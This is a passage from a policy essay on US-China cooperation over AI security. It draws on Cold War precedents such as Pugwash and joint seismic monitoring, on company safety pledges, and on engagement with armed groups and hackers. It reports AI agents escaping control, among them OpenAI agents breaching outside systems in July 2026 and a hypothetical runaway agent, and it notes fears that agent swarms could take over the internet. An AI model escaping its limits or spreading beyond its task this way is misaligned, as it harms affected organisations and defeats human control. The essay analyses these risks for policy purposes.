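A message is more convincing if sending it would spoil a real attack. Washington might tell China how to shut the agent down and list every system it had entered, including some that Chinese investigators had not found. If Beijing expected such help after 60% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, receiving it would lower Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack to about 3%. Chinese technicians could test the shutdown method within minutes, much as Soviet crews could watch the American planes in 1967.

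The calculation also shows how weak reporting rules could harm the United States. If the company told nobody, Washington would not know to send a warning, and Beijing might take the silence as a sign of guilt. If Beijing instead knew how patchy American reporting was, and expected a warning after only 30% of accidents, it could infer very little from silence. A warning would raise its suspicion from 30% to 36%, because an attacker would be more likely than an innocent government to send one. A federal duty to report would make American warnings more believable, but Lee and Hedlin note that bills to create one have stalled in Congress.

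## Companies and scientists as partners in security cooperation

In the Chengdu example, the first people who could know about the runaway agent work for a private company. Similarly, OpenAI itself revealed that its agents were behind the July breach, which also hit a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Private companies hold most of the frontier models, the records of what those models did, and many of the best methods for testing them. The US government could order a company to hand over its records, but it would probably need the company's engineers to explain them. An agreement on frontier models therefore depends on the companies even if only governments sign it. Scientists outside the companies are also useful because they can sometimes keep talking to foreign colleagues after official talks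 have stopped.

### Four roles

A company or scientist can take part in security cooperation in four ways:

- An informant tells a government something it doesn't know, such as that an agent has escaped.
- A negotiator carries ideas or draft terms between governments.
- A verifier checks whether someone is keeping a promise.
- A party bound by the rules has to keep the promise itself.

These roles call for different qualities. An informant needs access to the facts, a negotiator needs the trust of both sides, and a verifier needs independence from whoever it is checking. Rules work best on a party that has something to lose by breaking them. OpenAI is a good informant about its own models because it knows more about them than anyone else, but it is a poor verifier of them because it is not independent. A university professor may be a good negotiator but cannot make any company keep a promise.

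### Pugwash and the treaty on missile defence

The Pugwash conferences are the best-known case of scientists acting as negotiators. They began in 1957 with money from the businessman Cyrus Eaton and brought together leading scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries. American and Soviet scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy with each other.

By 1964 American participants were trying to persuade their Soviet colleagues that anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, were dangerous. The cheapest answer to such a defence is to build enough warheads to overwhelm it, so defences would speed up the arms race. Defences could also make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy 800 of an enemy's 1,000 missiles. The remaining 200 could still ruin the attacker, which is a good reason not to attack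 unless the attacker can shoot them down.

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited themselves to two defended sites each, and two years later they cut this to one. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Pugwash scientists helped persuade the Soviet government to accept limits on missile defence. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument for such limits in January 1964, but he was more sympathetic by the end of the year, after further informal meetings. Two of the Americans who met him thought those meetings had changed his mind. Soviet participants also had personal links to their country's leaders, who followed the conferences closely. The Soviet government later justified the limits in much the same terms as the Americans, both in public and in private.

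The evidence that American scientists persuaded Soviet ones is fairly good. It is much harder to show that the Soviet scientists then persuaded their leaders, because there is very little direct evidence of what they told them. Russian Peace and Democracy's interview notes, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, record that Evangelista found less in the Soviet archives than he might have hoped. Soviet leaders could have heard the same argument from American officials. They also wanted an agreement to improve relations with Washington, and may already have concluded that their own defences would not work.

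Soviet leaders may have still believed in missile defence and probably needed the scientists' argument to give it up, or they may have already lost faith in it and would have signed the treaty anyway. The surviving evidence fits both explanations about equally well. Evangelista concludes only that such networks "at times" played a crucial role in Soviet policy. Pugwash is also famous partly because a treaty followed. Historians pay less attention to meetings that produced no results, so the case cannot show how often unofficial talks succeed.

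### American seismologists in Kazakhstan

Private scientists acted as verifiers in 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests the previous August, but President Ronald Reagan refused to stop American ones. At a workshop in Moscow that May, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that Soviet and American scientists monitor both countries' test sites together. Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an adviser to Gorbachev, got his government's approval within days. The NRDC and the Academy signed an agreement on 28 May.

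Cochran (1987) recalls in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that the NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. The first station opened in Kazakhstan on 9 July. The same day, the Communist Party's Central Committee endorsed the project and ordered the party's propaganda department to promote it in Pravda and on television (*CPSU CC Resolution*, 1986). One of the American scientists had told a reporter that he strongly suspected the Soviets of having motives beyond science (Los Angeles Times, *Seismology Experts*). He still thought the experiments were worth doing.

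By the end of August there were three stations, each about 200 kilometres from the test site. They were meant to show that instruments inside a country could detect secret tests. They also helped with an old dispute over whether Soviet tests had broken the 150-kiloton limit. The rock under the Kazakh site carries shock waves better than the rock under Nevada, so a Soviet bomb looked bigger from a distance than an American bomb of the same size.

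Seismologists usually find that an explosion's magnitude rises by about 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield. If the rock added 0.2 to the magnitude, analysts who ignored this would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.85, so a legal test of 100 kilotons would look like an illegal one of 185 kilotons. The Kazakh stations could help correct this error by recording American tests, whose yields the US government knew. This would work because a wave loses as much strength travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as in the other direction. Cochran reported that the early data were consistent with Soviet compliance.

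Both governments restricted the scientists. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, a military official flew in before each test to seal the instruments, and the stations were off for about half of the next few weeks. Cochran replied that the project was meant to detect unannounced tests, and that the Soviets now had to tell his group about the others in advance. This is a fair defence of an experiment, but under a real test ban, a host that could switch off the instruments could also hide a violation.

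The Reagan administration required Soviet seismologists to watch a nuclear test and a demonstration of the buried cable that the two governments used in 1988 before they could visit the American stations. According to Cochran, as reported in the Los Angeles Times (1986), the official reason was that the visitors did not represent their government. The seismologists did not get to Nevada until about two years after the project began.

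The project attracted attention in Washington, and in August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop all but the smallest American tests if the Soviet Union did the same. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) credits Soviet openness with a dramatic effect on the House, though all three took part in these efforts and have an interest in the story. Winning over the Senate took six more years. In September 1987 the two governments announced full negotiations on testing, but Gorbachev already wanted a test ban, which was why he had let the Americans in. The case shows that private scientists can gain access that no government inspector has when the host wants them there, but not that they could get in against the host's wishes.

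Friendly access can also mislead. In 1987 Velikhov took members of Congress and Cochran's group to a large radar in Siberia that the US government said violated the missile defence treaty. The visitors correctly saw that it was designed for early warning rather than for directing a battle. But the treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's borders, so the radar still violated it, as the Soviet foreign minister admitted two years later.

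Unofficial meetings also produced at least one important new idea. At a workshop in 1991, the physicist Thomas Neff suggested to a Soviet deputy minister that the Soviet Union dilute uranium from unwanted warheads and sell it as fuel for power stations. Von Hippel and colleagues report that the resulting deal disposed of the uranium from about 20,000 warheads and supplied about half the fuel for American reactors for two decades. The idea suited both governments because Moscow needed money and the US government feared that the uranium would reach the black market.

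### Dialogues among AI scientists

The closest AI equivalent of Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI who work in Canada, and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines for AI. No system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its ability to do these things.

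The July breach shows that such rules still need a lot of work. The head of Anthropic describes the economic damage as minimal, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's agents broke the rule on cyberattacks or only came close.

Xi praised Yao's work in a public letter in 2024, so Yao may have the kind of access that Soviet scientists had. That does not show that Xi's calls for human control of AI came from the dialogues. Contacts have also continued. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as participants, alongside researchers from the Shanghai AI Lab and a Chinese government research academy. Scientists from rival countries can still work on a common document, but their participation is little evidence of their influence at home.

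### What companies have promised

Companies have also accepted rules for themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to decide which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later. The signatories were supposed to publish their policies by February 2025. Several American companies did so, but the Chinese ones did not.

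In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a separate set of commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance with government backing. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers and be more open about how the models work. The Chinese text did not include the Seoul promise to stop if the risks became too great.

Both sets of promises are voluntary, and neither gives foreigners a way to check that they are kept. Signing also did little to build trust between governments. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its export blacklist, saying the company's research was helping to modernise China's armed forces.

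### The call to pace the frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 people signed (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down AI development, in case that became necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they did not ask for a pause. They were mainly concerned that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, which is the problem in the stag hunt.

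Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further that September. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in July might be able to take over the internet, and thought that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, with access similar to an employee's, and report incidents and broken promises.
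- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. By November it had begun working with such evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

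In the two essays, Amodei acts as an informant and offers his company as a party bound by rules. He would be a poor negotiator with China. In his November essay, he wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Tarun Chhabra (2025), who leads Anthropic's national security policy, told the Senate that AI companies have a responsibility to put America's national security first. He also said that Anthropic refuses to serve businesses anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. These positions are compatible, like Bessent's two policies, but they give Beijing little reason to see Anthropic as neutral.

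Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. Trump also rejected a slowdown. He later talked of "joint guardrails", but there is no public evidence that Amodei's essay prompted this.

### Commercial interest and competition law

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to go public, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays in front. Rules can also hurt small competitors more than large ones. If a team of evaluators costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one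 that earns $100 million.

A proposal can be good even if it serves the proposer's interests. It is more credible if the proposer gives something up even when nobody else follows, and if outsiders can check it. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators meets both conditions well. An industry-wide speed limit meets the first less well, because Anthropic would slow down mainly if its competitors did too. Governments could reduce the burden on small companies by applying the rules only to developers of the most powerful models.

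Competition law is a more practical obstacle. Companies that agree to release products more slowly look much like a cartel restricting output, and in the United States a good motive alone does not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

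*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier plan for AI companies, proposed that when a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause the related work and notify other developers, who would also pause until they had suitable precautions. Companies could do this voluntarily, sign a contract with each other, hire the same auditor or follow a law that required it. A contract between competitors carries an obvious legal risk, which a law requiring the pause would largely remove. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The employees' letter avoided this problem by asking the government to act, since American law generally protects competitors who lobby together.

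### Candour, spying and the missing mandate

Employees of AI companies may not feel free to say what they think. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the letter's list of signatories from the day it came out, shows that 267 of the 1,134, almost a quarter, signed anonymously. They may have been worried about their employers or about publicity, but experts who stay anonymous are of little use at a meeting with foreign scientists.

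Soviet scientists at Pugwash were under much greater pressure. Their government decided who could go and kept watch on them, and Evangelista thinks that one participant, a KGB agent, may have reported directly to the leadership. This surveillance made it riskier for Soviet scientists to be honest, but it also gave American arguments another route to the Kremlin, which the Americans wanted. The same may be true of talks with Chinese scientists today. Americans who attend should assume that Chinese officials will learn what they say, and should choose their subjects accordingly.

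Scientists and the heads of AI companies are unelected. This matters little when they report an accident or suggest an idea that governments can reject, but much more if they decide among themselves how fast a technology should arrive. In September 2026 the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the leading companies to work together on pacing, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). But the letter has no legal force, and the lawmakers represent only part of one country. Amodei's second essay proposes federal legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. If Congress passed it, this would deal with both the lack of a mandate and the competition problem.

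### Topics for unofficial talks

Scientists and company staff can discuss a good deal without helping a rival. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for subjects that US-China talks could cover without spreading knowledge of how to build AI with military or other harmful uses, or revealing, against a government's wishes, how capable its country's AI is. The table summarises their advice.

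| Theme | Safer to discuss | What could give too much away |
|---|---|---|
| Company practices | Lessons from risk assessments and outside audits | Audit details that reveal a model's design or training data |
| National rules | Whether one regulator works better than several | Dangerous abilities seen in unreleased models |
| International rules | Red lines and possible new institutions | Private experiments that show which abilities are coming next |
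| Keeping dangerous AI from other countries | When researchers should withhold results | How a company protects its model weights |
| How disasters could happen | Published research on accidents and misuse | Safety failures in unreleased models |
| Safety techniques | Detecting unusual behaviour, and keeping AI systems safe when they interact | Techniques that also make a model more useful |

Bucknall and colleagues consider it fairly safe to compare tests for abilities that would help an AI evade human oversight, but riskier to compare tests of hacking skill.

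Discussing even a safe topic can reveal information about a company's models. If a company says it has started testing whether its models can help with biological weapons, listeners may conclude that the models have become capable enough to need testing. They may draw a similar conclusion if the company suddenly tightens its precautions, or if its experts keep returning to one kind of disaster. Participants can reduce this risk by preparing a list of topics and relying on published examples.

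Guest and Williams accept that a discussion of AI accidents would be more useful without these limits, because companies could then describe failures in models they had not released. They do not say how much secrecy a government should give up for greater safety. They also leave out the risk that attending a meeting makes participants easier to spy on. Limiting the topics does not reduce that risk, so a company that sends its engineers to Beijing or San Francisco should also make sure they leave their work laptops at home.

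## Armed groups, criminals and hackers

While the engineers and scientists who join security talks usually want to prevent harm, armed groups, criminal gangs and hacker collectives often want to cause it or profit from it. Governments can try to keep dangerous technology away from such groups (denial). Alternatively, a government or humanitarian organisation can try to persuade a group to limit how it uses the technology it already has (engagement).

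During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Bessent told CNBC (2026) that the United States and China would agree on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports that officials had warned criminals or terrorists might use Anthropic's Mythos model to disrupt markets and the global financial system.

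### What criminals and armed groups can already do

Criminals have used AI agents for serious hacking since at least 2025. That August, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic could ban the accounts because the model ran on computers it controlled, but it could not have stopped a criminal who ran an open model on their own computer.

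Armed groups have made more visible use of drones. In the same month, a drone attack on a police helicopter in Colombia killed at least 12 officers, and the government blamed a faction of former FARC guerrillas. A person usually flies such drones by remote control, so the attack is evidence that cheap drones have spread, but not that armed groups have autonomous weapons. Autonomy would still be valuable to them, because armies often stop drones by jamming the radio link to the pilot, and a drone that finds its own target doesn't need that link.

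The most feared use is in biology. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* warns that AI tools might help an attacker disperse a pathogen, a step that otherwise holds back many would-be users of biological weapons. This is a forecast, whereas the extortion and the drone attacks have already happened.

### Resolution 1540 and the case for denial

In April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, the main international law on keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. Two months earlier the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan had confessed to running a network that sold nuclear technology to other countries. The resolution forbids states to help non-state actors obtain these weapons. Every state must also make it a crime for these groups or individuals to try, and must guard dangerous materials, keep track of them and control their export.

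The United States, Russia and China all voted for the resolution. Under it, each state polices its own territory, so none has to let a rival's inspectors in, which avoids most of the transparency-security trade-off. This also makes enforcement uneven. A UN committee collects reports on what governments have done, but it cannot punish those that do little.

Resolution 1540 obliges states to stop terrorist groups from making germ weapons with any tools, including AI, though it does not mention AI. An equivalent rule for AI models would be much harder to enforce. Nuclear material is easier to control. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that a first bomb would take about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which few countries can produce and guards can lock up.

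A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours and leaves the original in place. If a company publishes the weights and 1,000 people download them, deleting 999 of those copies achieves almost nothing, because the remaining one can still be copied. Users can also remove a model's safety training by training it further, usually for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to build.

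Governments still have some control through computing power. A gang would need at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each just to hold that model in memory. Most gangs would have to rent the chips, and governments could require rental companies to check who their customers are. But smaller models run on a single computer, and they keep improving.

It is therefore easier to delay these groups' access to AI than to prevent it. Because open models trail the best closed ones by some months, defenders have a little time to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model. In May 2026 the US Treasury used such a delay to help the 11 largest American banks fix weaknesses in their software, AsiaOne reports. Bessent later said the United States should worry more about "resilience and defense", according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026).

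Denying armed groups one source of a weapon can lead them to find others, as happened with landmines. Production and trade have largely stopped under the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, so fewer armed groups can get factory-made mines. But Human Rights Watch's *Landmine Stockpiles and Their Destruction* (2019) found that most groups using mines had started making their own from local materials. Others stole them from government stocks or dug them out of minefields. Denial may well have reduced the number and quality of mines these groups had, but the groups could still use them.

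### Commitments that armed groups accept

The case for engagement starts with groups that have obtained weapons or technology despite efforts to keep these from them. If a group can make its own mines or run its own copy of an AI model, outsiders can fight it or try to influence its choices. Many armed groups have reasons to show restraint. They need support from local civilians, hope to govern one day, and risk injuring their own fighters with the mines they lay. Yet only states can join most treaties, so a group's leaders may feel little obligation to follow rules they had no part in agreeing to.

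Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation founded in 2000, offers armed groups a Deed of Commitment. Under the text published by Geneva Call (2023), a group that signs gives up all use, production, storage and transfer of anti-personnel mines, including homemade devices that a victim sets off. The group must also help clear mines and let Geneva Call and other independent organisations check its conduct.

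Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?* explains that a group must accept the whole text unchanged, usually after long discussions, and that its political and military leaders sign it. Before they can sign, the group must have a chain of command that carries orders to every level, and Geneva Call's staff must have direct access to the territory the group controls. Geneva Call keeps talking to groups that fail either condition.

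By 2008, 35 armed groups in ten countries and territories had agreed to the mine ban, according to Geneva Call (2008). Geneva Call (2007) reported "overall compliance" with the ban on using, making, acquiring and transferring mines. Twenty signatories had helped clear mines, destroy stocks or do similar work, and 29 had cooperated with monitoring.

Some groups took substantial steps. Geneva Call says the Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, destroyed more than 10,000 stored mines after signing. The YPG, a Kurdish force in Syria, reportedly cleared more than 90,000 mines and other explosive devices between 2013 and 2017. The authorities in Puntland, a self-governing part of Somalia, took a smaller step, destroying 48 mines in July 2008, according to a press release reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross.

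Destroyed mines are good evidence that a promise had some effect, because a group that expected to break its promise would want to keep its mines. The evidence for overall compliance is weaker, because Geneva Call was judging its own programme, partly from information the groups supplied. Its entry conditions also favour disciplined groups that tolerate visitors, and those groups might have behaved better anyway. Comparisons between members and non-members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have the same selection problem.

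Geneva Call investigates alleged violations. Its first verification mission went to the Philippines in January 2002 to investigate the Moro Islamic Liberation Front's compliance. It normally raises confirmed violations with a group's leaders in private, and would consider public exposure or cancelling a Deed only in the most serious cases. It says it has never reached that point, which could mean that signatories behave well or that Geneva Call is reluctant to lose access.

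Engagement also long failed to persuade some major users of mines, including guerrillas in Colombia and opposition groups in Myanmar, to sign. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) still listed both countries among 13 where armed groups were using anti-personnel mines. Geneva Call's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes some groups as open to humanitarian rules, though adherence overall "appeared inconsistent".

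Geneva Call now has five Deeds, covering mines, children, sexual violence, health care and starvation. None is specifically about AI or drones, but the health care Deed could still apply if a signatory attacked a clinic with an autonomous drone, because signatories promise to protect clinics whatever the weapon.

### Red Cross rules for civilian hackers

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, thousands of civilians joined hacking campaigns on both sides. In October 2023 two ICRC advisers published eight rules for these hackers, based on the existing laws of war. Under the rules, hackers should not attack civilian targets, hospitals, humanitarian organisations or systems that people need to survive. They should avoid tools that spread by themselves and cause indiscriminate damage, and do what they can to limit harm to civilians when they attack military targets. They should neither threaten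 violence to spread terror nor encourage others to break the law, and they should obey the rules even if their enemies don't.

The leader of Killnet, a pro-Russian group that had attacked the websites of American hospitals, asked the BBC why he should listen to the Red Cross, but within days he said he accepted its rules. The IT Army of Ukraine, whose Telegram channel had about 160,000 followers, said it would do its best to follow them, even if this put it at a disadvantage. Anonymous Sudan, a group that had worked with Killnet, called the rules unworkable and said it would have to break them.

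The groups gave up nothing by making these promises, and no monitors like Geneva Call's were checking whether they kept them. Three weeks later the IT Army said it had knocked out three internet providers in Russian-occupied territory. Civilians relied on those providers, and Russian forces may have too. Under the rules, the hackers should have weighed the military value of the attack against the harm to civilians.

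The Red Cross still got two enemies to name the same limits in public. Each could then accuse the other of breaking its word as well as the law, although both had reasons to do so whether or not the accusations were true.

The rule against tools that spread by themselves matters more as hackers adopt AI agents. A group might tell an agent to attack an army's supply system and find that it has moved on to a hospital that uses the same software. The hackers would need to restrict which systems the agent can reach and keep a way to stop it. OpenAI's engineers failed to do this in July 2026.

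### Objections to engagement

Governments often object that talks make a group look legitimate. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which sets minimum rules for civil wars, addresses this concern by stating that applying those rules does not change the legal status of either side. Geneva Call says the same of the Deeds of Commitment that armed groups sign with it.

That answers the legal point, but there is still the political problem that signing a Deed can give an armed group prestige. Leaders sign in the room in Geneva's City Hall where governments adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864, and the canton of Geneva signs as custodian. The ceremony is probably part of the attraction for a group that wants recognition. In 2006 the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which was fighting the Turkish state, signed the mine ban, and Turkey protested. A government has to decide whether fewer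 mines are worth some extra prestige for its enemy. Private talks without a ceremony would give the group less prestige, but also less reason to agree.

Leaders may also be unable to keep their promises because their members don't obey them. This is a serious problem with hacker collectives, where followers may be anonymous and can leave at any time. If only one in a thousand of the IT Army's 160,000 followers ignored the rules, 160 people could still attack hospitals. The organisers have some control because they choose targets and distribute attack software. They could leave hospitals off the target list, but they could not stop a skilled member from working alone.

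Criminal gangs have similar difficulties, and sometimes less interest in restraint. In March 2020 the extortion gang Maze promised to leave medical organisations alone during the pandemic. Days later it published personal records it had already stolen from a British company that tests medicines. Another gang, LockBit, apologised in December 2022 after a partner attacked a children's hospital in Toronto. It gave the hospital a free tool to unlock its files and said it had expelled the partner. LockBit evidently had a rule against such attacks and some power to enforce it, but it acted only after the attack had disrupted the hospital.

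Training can make a group more dangerous as well as more careful. A fighter who learns to clear mines safely also learns to collect them for reuse, which is one of the ways groups obtain mines. Geneva Call's partners can limit this risk by doing the technical work themselves. In Puntland, for example, specialists from the Mines Advisory Group helped destroy the stockpile of mines.

The risk of training these groups depends on its content. Telling hackers which targets are illegal gives them almost no new skill. Helping an armed group's drones better distinguish soldiers from civilians would be much riskier, because the same improvement would help the drones hit soldiers. Engagement on AI should therefore cover only which targets are illegal, human control and ways to stop an attack, and leave out advice on making the systems work better.

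American law may forbid even harmless training. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court heard a case brought by Americans who wanted to teach the PKK to settle disputes peacefully through international law. The United States had listed the PKK as a foreign terrorist organisation, and federal law bans "material support" for such groups, including training and expert advice. The court upheld the ban by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that support for peaceful work could free up resources for violence and lend a group legitimacy. The maximum prison sentence for providing material support is now 20 years in most cases.

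The ruling still allows people to speak independently in a group's favour, and it covers only organisations on the government's list. The law also allows the Secretary of State, with the Attorney General's agreement, to approve training that the group could not use for terrorism. An organisation based in Switzerland runs less risk than an American one, though its American staff might still face prosecution. But in February 2025 the State Department added several Latin American drug cartels to the list, so an American who advised a cartel on restraint in using drones could now be committing a crime.

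These replies are strongest when partial success is still useful. Suppose 20 groups promise to give up a weapon and each has a 90% chance of keeping its word. If the weapon is a landmine, about 18 groups will probably stop using it, and fewer people will be maimed. If it is an engineered pathogen, the chance that all 20 keep their word is only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and a single breach could be a catastrophe. Engagement is therefore a reasonable policy for drones and ordinary hacking, but governments cannot rely on it for weapons of mass destruction, where they need denial, backed by defences in case denial fails.

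### Rivals facing the same attackers

Rival governments should find it easier to cooperate against criminals and terrorists than to limit their own weapons, because such cooperation doesn't require either side to give up any strength. Brookings argues that the United States and China share an interest in preventing AI-enabled attacks on their infrastructure and public safety, and that they are unusually well placed to act because most of the world's best models and most powerful computing clusters are in the two countries.

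A shared enemy can be more of a problem for one rival than for the other. In 2021 the REvil gang, whose members included Russians, extorted money from American companies, and President Biden pressed Putin to act. In January 2022 Russia's security service raided the gang and detained 14 suspects, saying it was acting on an American request. Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and cooperation on cybercrime collapsed. Russian-speaking gangs generally avoided Russian targets, so Moscow had little reason of its own to arrest them. It could arrest them as a favour to Washington and stop when relations broke down.

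China has more reason to worry about AI, because attackers anywhere can use open models against Chinese systems. Bessent says Chinese officials had not realised how powerful China's open models were. He told Brown's interviewer that an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic had helped to change their minds. Chinese officials have not confirmed this account, and Bessent has an interest in it because it suggests that Beijing needs American help.

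Bessent has repeatedly named non-state actors as a subject for US-China talks on AI. After preparatory talks in New York in September, he told reporters he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). The next day he said the two sides should agree on the leading dangers of AI, "whether it's uncontrollable agents, whether it's non-state actors, and cyber non-state actors", as *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports. In October he said the talks had covered how such actors might use AI for cyber or biological threats.

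That is his account of the talks. The two governments' September texts do not define "incident", and Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model or an AI-enabled intrusion would count. A criminal gang might steal a model or carry out such an intrusion without either government knowing.

Suppose a gang steals the weights of an American model and starts using it against American and Chinese banks. Washington could help the Chinese banks by describing the attacks it expects, but it would have to admit the theft, and Chinese spies might start looking for the stolen copy. Details of the attacks themselves would be easier to share. Stanciuc cites a report in Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper, that the American side intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

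A joint policy of denial would be harder to negotiate. Bessent describes Chinese models as 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones, without guardrails, and available to import anywhere in the world. If that is the danger, the obvious remedy is for Chinese companies to stop publishing the weights of their strongest models. They would lose foreign users and influence, while American companies, which sell access to closed models, would lose much less. Beijing could reasonably suspect that the request was motivated by competition. The two governments could avoid some of this suspicion by setting the same limit on open models from both countries, based on tests for a few abilities such as helping to make a biological weapon.

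An attack on French supermarkets in October 2026 gave the two governments an early chance to discuss a common threat. According to China's Ministry of State Security, hackers used remote controls to reach the refrigeration systems of hundreds of large stores, turned on the defrosting function and set the temperature to 50°C. The ministry used the case to warn Chinese businesses about weak passwords and exposed equipment. French authorities blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard, a state force. Bessent then said that the attackers had used a Chinese model. Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* quotes a Chinese professor who objected that Bessent had offered no public technical evidence.

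Both governments saw the attack as a warning but drew different lessons from it. If Bessent was right, American and Chinese engineers could have compared evidence of how the hackers used the model and how its maker might prevent such use in future. Instead, he made the accusation in a speech in Washington. In AsiaOne's report of his interview after the Shenzhen summit, he announced no joint action against hackers who use such models.
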